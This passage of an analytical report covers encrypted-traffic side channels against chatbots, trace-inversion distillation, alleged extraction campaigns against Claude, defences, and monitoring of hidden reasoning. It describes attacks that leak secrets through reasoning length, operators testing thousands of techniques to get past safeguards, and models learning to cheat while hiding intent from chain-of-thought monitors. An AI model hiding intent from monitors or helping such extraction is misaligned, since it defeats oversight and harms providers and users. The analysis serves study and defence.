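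Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes some of the fixes. OpenAI added a field with random text of varying length to each streamed message, Microsoft copied this on its Azure service, and Mistral added a similar field. Microsoft does not consider the remaining leak on Azure a practical risk.

That can be true even with a score of 92.9 percent after padding, because a high score can come with many false alarms when the topic is rare. In the main test, Azure's GPT models scored between 90 and 93 percent even without padding. If one conversation in 10,000 were a target and an attacker wanted to catch a tenth of the targets, a projected 2.3 percent or less of the conversations flagged on those models would be targets. Still, Microsoft was judging its own product, and the attack on one Azure model kept improving as the researchers collected more data.

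A response may also lose the provider's padding before it reaches the user. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots sent only large, padded messages of several thousand bytes. But many other chatbots get their answers from a provider's API. Even if the provider pads or batches its messages, the company running the chatbot may unpack them and stream the text to its own users one token at a time.

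The researchers trained classifiers to sort medical and legal conversations into ten topics. For medical conversations, the classifiers identified the topic 92 percent of the time in traffic from a chatbot built on GPT-4o, compared with 73 percent in traffic straight from the API. For legal conversations, the figures were 89 and 81 percent. Random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

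Zhang and colleagues then had language models reconstruct both sides of the conversation. They claim to have recovered about 70 percent of the information on average. That figure measures similarity, not the share of words they got right, and the medical prompts were so alike that the attacker's own examples already resembled the victim's. Real conversations would probably be harder to reconstruct.

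The study also describes Cloudflare as the only company known to pad its API traffic, though OpenAI had added its random field in August. The researchers may have tested OpenAI's API before then.

### What the traffic still gave away in 2026

*SkillWatermark* (2026) considers the 2024 token-length attack ineffective under current conditions because of padding and batching. Its own attack uses text embedded in an agent's instructions to make the agent's traffic form recognisable patterns, which carry private information to an observer. As in Green's experiment, the attacker influences what the model does instead of waiting for a leak.

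Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models. Their classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy. It also often identified which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as programming or summarising. The abstract gives 76.7 percent accuracy for this, but the detailed results give 67.4 percent. Random guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time.

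The most useful features for identifying the model were bursts, or runs of messages in the same direction. Bursts alone gave 94.2 percent accuracy, compared with 95.7 percent for all features in the same test. Removing either packet-size or timing features made almost no difference, because bursts contained much of the same information. A provider that disguises only packet sizes or only timing may therefore gain little.

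Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded groups of agents working together on ten kinds of task. They could identify the task from a single agent's traffic 66.5 to 78 percent of the time, depending on how the agents were organised. But they ran all the models on their own server, which streamed each piece of text in a separate message without padding. Their results therefore apply to an unprotected service and may overstate the leak from commercial services that pad or batch messages.

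Companies can use the same clues to find AI agents that their staff run without permission. *ANT* (2026) provides 276,417 recorded network connections for developing such methods. But *Detecting Shadow AI* warns that the results are only probable, don't identify the program or the user, and can come close to revealing the content of conversations.

Hiding every pattern would add a lot of traffic. *Rate-Distortion Function for Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Defense* (2026) reviews defences developed for web browsing. One of them, BuFLO, removes the distinguishing features but more than doubles the traffic. Another, WTF-PAD, increased traffic by less than 60 percent, but a better classifier later defeated it.

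### Recordings from before a fix

A provider that starts padding its messages cannot change traffic an observer has already recorded. Destroying an encryption key would not help either, because the observer never decrypts anything. Someone who recorded a user's traffic in early 2025 can still analyse it with a classifier built later.

The observer needs examples of unpadded traffic to train the classifier. If they did not collect any before the fix, they can ask the model similar questions and calculate the message sizes that the old format would have produced. Zhang and colleagues similarly reconstructed some of their data from the text of API replies. The original timing is harder to reproduce, and the method becomes less reliable once the provider retires the model.

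For future conversations, Microsoft advises users to avoid very sensitive topics on untrusted networks, to use a virtual private network (VPN), and to turn off streaming where they can. A VPN hides from the local network which service the user is contacting, though message sizes and timing may still give clues to it. Without streaming, an observer sees one large message instead of hundreds of small ones, but can still estimate the answer's length from the message's size and the wait before it.

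### Why padding does not stop Green's attack

A provider could pad reasoning blocks too, for example to the next multiple of 16 kilobytes. This would hide small differences in size. But in Green's experiment the attacker chooses the calculation, so they can pick one long enough to push the block into the next size. Binding a block to its account or conversation does not help, because the attacker does not replay anything.

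To remove the difference completely, the provider would have to make every reply take as long as the slowest one. Suppose a model generates 100 tokens a second and may reason for up to 50,000 tokens. A customer whose question needs 1,000 tokens would wait more than eight minutes instead of ten seconds. The provider would also have to hide the number of reasoning tokens, which customers need to check their bills.

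In Cryptography Engineering, Green suggests that models may have to decide whether a request is acceptable before they reason about it, but he notes that this decision often requires reasoning. A model that reasons about the secret while deciding whether to refuse could leak it in the same way.

Information may leak even if nobody asks for a special calculation. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's answers depend on a secret number in its input. The strongest clue was response length for GPT-5.4 and digit frequency for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

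Developers can protect secrets more simply than providers can, by keeping them out of the model's input. For example, if a shop's chatbot checks discount codes, the model can pass the customer's code to an ordinary program that returns only "valid" or "invalid". The model then never has the correct code, so the length of its reasoning cannot depend on it.

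## Copying a model from its visible answers, and the defences against it

A competitor who cannot access a model's hidden reasoning can still buy its answers through the API, and better encryption of reasoning blocks does not protect those answers. Answers alone are usually poor training material for a reasoning model because they leave out most of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, addressed this by training a model to invent the missing reasoning.

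### How trace inversion works

In trace inversion, the attacker starts with a surrogate, an open reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. The attacker runs the surrogate on 10,000 questions from OpenThoughts, a public collection of problems in mathematics, science, programming and logic, and collects a trace t and an answer y for each question x. Another model then condenses each trace into a summary b, written to resemble the summaries that commercial providers show.

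The attacker uses this material to train an inversion model, which works backwards from the question, answer and summary to a trace. Training lowers the quantity

−log p(t | x, y, b),

where p is the probability that the inversion model assigns to the surrogate's real trace.

The attacker then sends 10,000 different questions to the target, the commercial model they want to copy, and collects its answers and summaries. The inversion model generates a trace for each question, and the attacker trains a student on these invented traces, each followed by the target's real answer.

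One question in the paper is to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). The target's answer is one equation and its solution, k = −1/3. The invented trace is much longer. It restates the problem, works out what "parallel" requires, and checks whether a negative result is allowed and whether there are other solutions. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the target did any of this, but training the student only requires a trace that leads sensibly from the question to the right answer.

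Zhang and colleagues compared the invented traces with real ones by using DeepSeek-R1, an open model, as the target. Its real traces averaged 6,131 tokens and the invented ones 4,972. The paper's introduction reports "81% token recovery", which is the ratio of these two lengths, not the share of tokens that the inversion model got right. The invented traces scored about 53 out of 100 on a measure of shared tokens. An untrained model asked to write out the reasoning scored 35, so part of the overlap comes from both traces discussing the same problem.

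### Which baseline belongs to which score

The main experiment used GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, as the target. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model small enough to train on two graphics processors. According to the abstract, trace inversion raised the student's score from 56.8 to 77.6 percent on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 11.7 to 42.3 percent on JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

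The lower figure in each pair is the score of a copy of the student trained on GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, which made it much worse. Before any training, the student scored 71.2 percent on MATH500 and 28.3 percent on JEEBench. Measured from those scores, trace inversion added 6.4 and 14 points, rather than about 21 and 31.

The full results for this student also include LiveCodeBench, a programming test. R1-Distill is a much smaller and weaker relative of R1.

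| What the student trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers | 58.0% | 21.5% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries | 56.8% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Invented traces, with R1 as surrogate | 77.6% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| R1's own traces | 79.8% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Invented traces, with R1-Distill as surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
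| R1-Distill's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |

An attacker with access to R1 would have got a better student by training it on R1's traces instead of using GPT-5 mini. This weakens the claim that the method stole GPT-5 mini's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain that R1 is about as good as GPT-5 mini, so its real traces are hard to beat with invented ones.

The rows for R1-Distill are better evidence. Training on R1-Distill's own traces made the student worse, but training on the traces invented with its help slightly improved the student on two of the three tests. The 10-point difference between the two on MATH500 must come largely from GPT-5 mini's answers and summaries, although the improvement over the untrained student was only 2 points.

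A later version of the paper replaces GPT-5 mini with GPT-5.4 mini, and its figures should not be mixed with the earlier ones. In that version, the student scored 76.0 percent on MATH500 after training on invented traces and 68.4 percent after training on answers alone. The untrained student again scored 71.2 percent, so training on invented traces raised its score by 4.8 points. R1's own traces took the student to 72.2 percent this time, so the commercial model did help the student more than the free one.

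### How far the students stayed behind

A model's output can still help teach reasoning when its trace is hidden, but all the students scored well below their teacher. The teacher, GPT-5 mini, scored 92.0 percent on MATH500 and 82.4 percent on JEEBench. The best student, trained on 15,000 questions, scored 80.8 and 47.3 percent.

Training on more questions raised the student's scores in mathematics and science. With 5,000 questions, it scored 67.0 percent on MATH500, which was below its score before training, and it passed that original score only with the larger sets. Programming scores fell slightly as the number of questions rose. That decline may be weak evidence about trace inversion, because GPT-5 mini scored 28.2 percent on LiveCodeBench in these tests, no better than the untrained student.

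The experiments also leave out the case that worries providers most, because both commercial targets and the students were small, cheap models. Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to be more useful when the target is much stronger than any surrogate the attacker can get. But it could be less useful, because an inversion model learns from problems that the surrogate has worked through, and may be unable to reconstruct the reasoning between a very hard question and a short, correct answer. Testing trace inversion on a leading model would settle this.

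The cost of collecting answers is too low to deter copying. The 10,000 answers from GPT-5 mini cost $70.13, or 0.7 cents each. Based on Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the average reasoning trace length, about $64 of this paid for reasoning tokens they never saw.

### The campaigns that Anthropic describes

Distillation is a standard technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation in developing its open model Olmo 3. CNAS reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its control. That definition would exclude an American start-up that did the same thing. Anthropic's definition depends instead on scale, secrecy and lack of permission.

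In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running such campaigns. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the operators allegedly used proxy services that resell it.

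One of the methods resembles trace inversion, with Claude as the inversion model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's operators gave Claude a finished answer and had it write out reasoning that could have led to it. They also had Claude grade other answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades to train a student model by reinforcement learning. The student generates its own attempts and training favours the ones that score well, so it learns from Claude's judgement without copying Claude's text.

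MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

The second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), appeared in September and named seven companies. It gives numbers for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted | Main activity alleged |
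|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Making Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Answering its own customers with Claude and saving the exchanges; replaying reasoning blocks |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Cleaning and grading captured reasoning |
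| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Putting its own users' sessions through Claude again |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the two totals cover different periods. Not every exchange is a stolen trace, either. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to build its research software, and that most of Zhipu's traffic went into cleaning text it had already collected.

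Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers, while the customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek models. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If this is right, the customers supplied realistic questions for free, and their private data went to a company they had not chosen. Anthropic reports that the forwarded material included working passwords and surveillance footage.

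Two companies allegedly got Claude's answers without attacking Claude directly. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to collect what customers sent and received.

### How strong the attributions are

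Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. In February it cited matching IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and reports from partners who had seen the same operators. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff.

Outsiders cannot check any of this because Anthropic has not published the underlying records. The proxies also mean that an account's owner is not a reliable guide to who sent a given request, since some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. An employee who uses Claude through a reseller for everyday programming would leave some of the same traces as a company-run campaign.

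OpenAI has made similar accusations. It told the US House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, regards this as corroboration. In its 30 September disclosure, OpenAI linked part of the July extraction campaign to people associated with Moonshot. Accusations from two companies with separate records are stronger evidence than accusations from one, but both companies compete with those they accuse. Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

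The accused companies have said little in public. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Moonshot had denied in July that it used distillation to make Kimi K3. The specific allegations, including the forwarding of customers' requests, remain Anthropic's claims.

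### Giving away less of the reasoning

A provider can shorten its reasoning summaries or stop showing them. The inversion model then has less text to work from and must guess more of the reasoning steps.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with R1 as the target and R1-Distill as the surrogate. Because R1's real traces are public, they could also compare the results with a student that had the genuine reasoning:

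| What Qwen trained on | MATH500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| R1's real traces | 79.8% | 44.8% |
| Traces invented from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% |
| Traces invented from answers only | 66.4% | 29.7% |

Without summaries, the student ended up worse than it started on MATH500 and barely better on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding summaries does not prevent the theft of capabilities, because the student still scored higher than one trained on answers alone. But that comparison matters little to an attacker, who could leave the student untrained. The method worked well even without summaries when R1 itself was the surrogate (77.6 percent on MATH500 and 44.9 percent on JEEBench), but in that case the attacker already had the target's own traces.

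The table also shows that hiding the trace still protects something. The share of the possible improvement that an attacker gets from invented traces is

(score with invented traces − original score) / (score with real traces − original score).

With summaries, the share of the gap recovered is about 48 percent on JEEBench and 7 percent on MATH500. For the other student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it is about 66 and 36 percent. Zhang and colleagues write that invented traces recover most of the gap, but if the gap is measured from the untrained student, this is true of only one of these four results.

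Summaries vary widely in how much they reveal. GPT-5 mini's were about a fifth as long as its traces, while those Zhang and colleagues made to train the inversion model were about a fourteenth. They think a closer match between the two would improve their attack. Cutting a provider's summaries from a fifth to a fourteenth of the trace length would presumably make the attack harder, but they did not test this on a commercial model.

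Anthropic says Claude now summarises its reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, but it gives no measurement of this effect. A shorter summary also makes it harder for ordinary users to find where an answer went wrong.

### Checking who the customer is

Account checks are meant to keep distillers out altogether. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which operators had exploited most. By September, it could require customers to prove their identity if an account showed signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail the check.

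It is unknown how much account bans reduce distillation, and the signs are not encouraging. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. After Anthropic banned the first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic moved to a second pool.

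A committee report summarised by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, also found that American developers had tightened access to their models after DeepSeek's distillation, but that Chinese users and companies had kept their access through proxies, resellers and intermediaries abroad. Much of the necessary software is public, and programmers had copied and modified two of the relay tools about 11,000 times.

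Some accounts would pass an identity check because they belong to real customers whose API keys the operators have stolen. A company that buys saved transcripts, as SenseTime allegedly did, doesn't need an account.

The burden on honest customers depends on how many have to go through the checks. Asking everyone for identity documents would put off people who value their privacy and exclude those without suitable papers. Asking only suspicious accounts is less intrusive, but a legitimate user who travels or connects through a VPN may look suspicious.

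### Limiting how much each account can ask

A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can make in a given time. If an attacker has n accounts and each may send L requests a day, the attacker can still send

n × L

requests a day, so doubling the number of accounts cancels out a limit that is twice as strict.

Anthropic's figures show how thinly operators can spread their traffic across accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds. A limit on requests per account could catch that, although it might also catch a busy programming agent. But Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests went through 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Xiaomi's averaged about 13 by the same measure. In the campaign that OpenAI described, the suspicious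 requests averaged about four per user over two days. Any limit low enough to stop these last three campaigns would make the service useless for ordinary work.

Trace inversion needs even less traffic. An attacker with 200 accounts could collect 10,000 answers in ten days by asking five questions a day from each.

Rate limits make copying a model harder because the attacker needs extra accounts, each with an email address, a means of payment and a connection that looks genuine. They are more useful when combined with account checks, which make each account harder to get.

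### Recognising coordinated traffic

Since each account may look normal on its own, providers also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's February post describes DeepSeek accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also gives an example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is building a training set.

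Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called distillation ultimately a technical question. Semafor reported that OpenAI uses machine learning and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate large amounts of synthetic data. Scoring is an ambiguous signal because many legitimate developers also score a model's answers, for example to find out whether a new version of their product works better than the old one.

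Neither company has published how many campaigns its detection misses or how many honest customers it flags. Because distillers are rare, even a low rate of false flags can mean that most flagged customers are honest. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 accounts, it would flag 90 distillers and 999 honest customers, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to distillers. These rates are invented, but they illustrate why a provider might ask a flagged customer for identification before banning the account. Providers can also reduce false flags by looking at groups of accounts, because hundreds of unrelated customers rarely share a payment card.

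Operators also test the defences. Anthropic says one developer sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. The safeguards rejected the vast majority, but a few techniques worked, and the developer used them in a larger campaign. Even when safeguards reject most attempts, then, the provider has to notice the testing and close the gaps before the operator can use them.

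Another of Anthropic's cases suggests that strong safeguards on one model mostly lead attackers to target other models instead. Zhipu's researchers first tried to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. They gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to be less well protected. The safeguards protected Fable but did less for the industry as a whole.

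Pattern detection, like other monitoring across requests, is hard to combine with zero data retention. A company with confidential work has to accept more scrutiny of how it uses the model.

### Making the output harder to learn from

A provider can also try to change the text so that student models learn less from it. Zhang and colleagues discuss two such proposals from 2025: antidistillation sampling, by Savani and colleagues, and DOGe, by Li and colleagues. Both produce reasoning traces that still lead to correct answers but are hard for a student model to imitate.

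Antidistillation sampling acts at the point where the software picks the next token. In outline, it replaces the model's usual probabilities with

new probability of token i ∝ pᵢ × exp(λdᵢ),

where pᵢ is the usual probability, dᵢ is an estimate of how much the token would harm a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose two tokens would continue a sentence equally well, with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. If the second is more harmful to a student, with d = 1 instead of 0, and λ is 1, its probability rises to about 64 percent.

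The loss of quality follows from the same formula. When λ is small, the model chooses between nearly equally good wordings, but when λ is large, it starts to pick tokens it would normally avoid, which makes the reasoning harder to read and more likely to go wrong. Users get the lower quality whether or not anyone is distilling the model.

Zhang and colleagues argue that trace inversion is immune to these defences because it uses only the target's answers and summaries. A strange hidden trace doesn't matter as long as the answers are correct. The logic is sound, but they did not test the attack against a model with such a defence. Their results also weaken the argument somewhat, since an attacker with only answers and a weak surrogate gained very little.

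An altered trace could still be useful as a second line of defence, because anyone who recovered the genuine traces, as Panfilov and colleagues did in July, would get text that teaches a student model badly. The attacker's obvious response is to have another model rewrite the text. According to Anthropic, Zhipu already put captured reasoning through Claude to clean it for training, and a step like that might remove the harmful wording along with everything else that looks odd. The defence should therefore work best against an attacker who trains on the text unchanged, and is much less effective against one who can rewrite it or replace it with invented traces.

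Older defences alter a model's output scores or add noise to them, but researchers developed most of these for image classifiers, and many language model APIs no longer return scores. Anthropic said in February that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's output less useful for distillation without making it worse for customers. It has not said how much these safeguards reduce the performance of a model trained on that output.

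### Testing a finished model for signs of copying

A provider that cannot prevent distillation may still want to prove that it happened. One way is to watermark the text by making the model use certain words slightly more often, in a pattern too weak for readers to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text may pick up the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether a watermark would survive trace inversion, where another model writes most of the training text. If it did, it would identify the source but would not stop people from using the copy.

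Without a watermark, an investigator has to look for resemblances between models. Panfilov and colleagues did this with Moonshot's Kimi K3. They began its reasoning with the opening words of Opus 4.8's decoded traces, and its answers became more like those of Opus.

One of their examples is a physics question about four photons in a ring of seven optical cavities. The inserted text is a single sentence identifying the type of system and describing the photons as "hard-core bosons", particles that cannot share a site. Kimi then began its visible answer with the same heading as Opus, "Setting Up the Problem", followed by two sentences that match the Opus answer almost word for word.

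The effect as a whole is very unlikely to be luck. If the inserted text made no difference, each answer would be as likely to move away from Opus as towards it, and the chance of at least 29 out of 30 moving closer would be

31 / 2³⁰,

or about 1 in 35 million. The open question is what causes the movement.

Training on Claude's hidden reasoning would explain the resemblance, but so would training on its visible answers. The second explanation fits the photon example at least as well, because the striking resemblance there is in the visible answer. The resemblance may also have arisen without copying. The inserted sentence describes the system in standard terms, and any good model that starts from the same description may choose the same textbook method and explain it in similar words.

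The same inserted text hardly changed Inkling's answers, which counts against that last explanation. But Inkling is only one model, and it may be less sensitive to inserted text of any kind. Inserting reasoning from several other models into Kimi, and Claude's reasoning into several models besides Kimi, would show whether the link between Kimi and Claude is unusual.

Another possibility is that some of "Kimi's" answers came from Claude itself, since Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude. Researchers can rule this out by running Kimi's published parameters on their own machines. The explanation also fits the results poorly. If Claude had been writing the answers, they should have resembled those of Opus before anyone inserted any text, but the overlap then was only about half as large as afterwards.

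How far the result should change anyone's mind depends on how much more likely it is under one explanation than another. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's hidden traces or only on its visible answers. If the observed shift had an 80 percent chance of appearing in the first case and a 60 percent chance in the second, the probability of the first would rise from 50 percent to

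0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57 percent.

Nobody knows the real values, but researchers could estimate them. With the provider's permission, they could train one copy of an open model on Claude-style traces and another on answers alone, then run the same test on both. Without that calibration, the Kimi result is decent evidence that Claude's text reached Kimi's training data by some route, but weak evidence that hidden reasoning did.

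Anthropic provides separate support from its account of the traffic, in which it claims to have seen Moonshot extracting and saving reasoning traces. It does not name Kimi K3 as the model that used them, although it names three versions of Qwen in Alibaba's case. Some of the material was also probably collected too late to be used in making Kimi K3, because Anthropic's count for Moonshot runs from May to July 2026, and by July Moonshot was already answering questions about how it had made the model.

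## What hiding the reasoning costs users and researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes the model harder to copy, but it also keeps the reasoning from researchers and honest customers. Panfilov and colleagues found evidence that encrypting the reasoning keeps harmful material from users, but also that it hides planted instructions and leaked data from the people they harm.

### What users lose

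When OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in 2024, Willison objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as someone who builds software on language models. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, developers paid for every reasoning token but at first did not get even a summary.

A developer whose program gives a wrong answer needs to know whether the model misread the question, lacked a fact or miscalculated, because each needs a different fix. Without the reasoning trace, the developer has to guess. An answer can also sound more certain than the reasoning behind it. In one trace that Panfilov and colleagues decoded, an agent was looking for the smallest number that met a mathematical condition. It found that 6,725 worked, tried some smaller numbers at random without success, and noted that this was "Not proof". The answer printed in the paper gives 6,725 without that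 caveat.

Users also cannot see which of their own data a trace contains. In their summary for Snyk, Panfilov and colleagues argue that this makes privacy violations "undetectable by design". Readable traces would mainly protect people who already check what they publish, since they could delete a password from a session log before publishing it. Most of the private items in the public logs were in text that users could already read.

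### An answer that came before the working

A summary is supposed to make up for some of this loss, but it can mislead. One example involves a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students. The problem asks for the smallest total distance from a point X to the five corners of a given pentagon ABCDE. That distance has the form m + n√p, and the required answer is m + n + p.

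The summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning shows an orderly derivation that starts with the law of cosines, finds two right-angled triangles and prepares to set up coordinates. But the decoded trace begins, "This is a known AIME problem. Answer 60. Let me recall."

The answer is 60, but the model wrote more than that number. It misidentified the problem as one from 2019, considered 38 as a possible minimum distance, then suggested 38 + 21√3, which would have made the answer 62. It also tried several times to derive the result properly.

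GPT-5.6 Sol's trace for the same problem shows what a real derivation looks like. The model split the five distances into two groups:

f(X) = (AX + CX + DX) + (BX + EX) ≥ 19√3 + 38.

The smallest possible total distance to A, C and D is 19√3, and the smallest to B and E is 38, the distance between them. One point achieves both minimums, so the shortest total is 38 + 19√3, and 38 + 19 + 3 = 60.

Panfilov and colleagues think Opus may have memorised the answer from its training data, though they cannot tell where the answer came from. Someone who read only the summary would think the model solved the problem by geometry. This matters because developers use such problems to measure ability, and a model that has memorised an answer may fail on a new problem of the same difficulty.

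### How often summaries mislead

Panfilov and colleagues report a "considerable number" of unfaithful summaries in the main part of their paper, but their closer check in an appendix suggests a milder problem. For that check, they decoded traces from the 2025 AIME, kept those within 5 percent of the original length (18 from Opus 4.8 and 15 from GPT-5.6 Sol), and compared each with its summary.

In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model gave the answer before deriving it. The researchers counted 8 of the 9 summaries as also giving the answer early. The ninth summary differed from its trace mainly in replacing "Let me verify by computing" with "Let me set up coordinates", but it also opens with the answer, so all nine seem to show that the answer came first. The summary of the pentagon problem does not, which suggests that this example came from outside the 18.

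The summaries are also good evidence that Opus itself put the answers at the start of its traces. Haiku 4.5, the decoder model, might have known some of the answers and inserted them there, but the provider's summariser worked from the original traces, and its summaries also give the answers early.

Other summaries were wrong in different ways. In one Opus trace, the model recalled a value for an area, marked it with a question mark, and dropped it after calculating that the area was 507√3. The summary presented a version of the abandoned value as fact, then gave the calculated one two sentences later. In a trace from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model worked through a long counting problem, but the summary contained no mathematics, only remarks about how to present the answer. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that a cheaper model struggled to summarise a more capable model's work, which would explain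 these errors without any attempt to deceive.

These examples prove that summaries can mislead, but 33 traces from one mathematics competition cannot show how often they do. Even if none of nine summaries hides an early answer, the true rate p could be fairly high. Solving

(1 − p)⁹ = 0.05

gives p ≈ 0.28, so a rate as high as 28 percent would still produce nine good summaries in a row 5 percent of the time. Rates for programming or medical questions could be different again. The providers have both the traces and the summaries, so they could measure this easily. If 5 percent of summaries were misleading, a random sample of 1,000 would normally put the estimate within about 1.4 percentage points of the truth.

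### Reasoning that people can barely read

Some decoded traces from GPT models are hard to follow even in full. GPT-5's decoded trace from the chemistry experiment began, "We need need comply, internal reasoning maybe pick topic and work through." In a published session where a user asked an agent to repair a broken operating system, the agent's trace mixed sensible remarks about memory addresses with fragments such as "But marinade" and "Time soared", and many of its sentences broke off after a word or two.

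Panfilov and colleagues describe such language as widespread in GPT models and apparently more common there than in Claude or Gemini, but they do not count how many traces contain it. The comparison between companies is also uncertain, because they used a different decoder for each one. GPT-5.6 Luna, which decoded the GPT traces, may have added some of the odd wording.

Luna is probably not the whole explanation. The decoded chemistry trace was as long as the original, and the researchers note that Schoen and colleagues reported similar oddities in 2025. The examples show that barely legible reasoning occurs, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does or to rank the companies.

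Strangely worded reasoning can still be sound. GPT-5.6 Sol's trace for the pentagon problem is mostly clipped notes, yet a patient mathematician could follow its proof. Few people would get much from the operating-system trace, however, so publishing traces would help users less than advocates of openness suggest. But a fluent summary can hide how nearly unreadable the underlying reasoning is, so users may trust it too much.

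### What concealment protects

A company that has spent heavily on training a better model has a strong commercial reason to hide its traces, because competitors could train their own models on any trace it published, and it could not undo the publication. Hidden traces can also contain harmful details that the model leaves out of its answer, as in the car-theft example.

The third argument concerns safety monitoring. OpenAI found that reasoning models often state their intentions plainly in their traces, for example writing "Let's hack" before cheating on a task. A second model can read the trace and flag the cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and answers.

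This works only while the traces remain candid. Suppose a developer tries to stop the cheating by training the model on the reward

R = task score − λ × (1 if the monitor flags the trace, otherwise 0),

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it in the trace. The second way also keeps any points that the cheating earns. OpenAI warns that models under strong supervision of this kind can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave.

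A company that showed raw traces to the public would be under pressure to make them polite, safe and flattering to the company. Training the model to write such traces could damage the company's own monitoring. Hiding the traces removes much of that pressure.

This is a good argument against training models to make their traces look acceptable, but a weaker one for hiding the traces. A provider could publish untrained traces with a warning, much as OpenAI already does for developers who use its gpt-oss models. Hiding traces also doesn't guarantee that they stay out of training. Panfilov and colleagues cite a May 2026 post by OpenAI researchers, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, about traces that had influenced training by mistake. It is unknown how strongly displaying traces publicly would push companies to train models to make them look acceptable.

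Some evidence suggests that models cannot easily manipulate their reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats this limitation as an advantage, because a model that struggles to shape its reasoning cannot easily hide things from a monitor. The limitation also makes traces more valuable to outsiders.

Concealment also leaves almost no one but the provider able to monitor the reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues argue that, commercial concerns aside, letting a large and varied group of users read unredacted traces would be safer. For example, when they asked Opus 4.8 whether it was misaligned, meaning whether its aims differed from what people intend, its trace included a full draft of an answer and a long discussion of how that draft would come across. A researcher with only the final answer could not separate the model's assessment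 from its concern with presentation. Outside researchers normally have very few traces from commercial models, but for a short time after the July attack, Panfilov and colleagues write, they could check old theories about hidden reasoning against real traces.

### Four options between hidden and open

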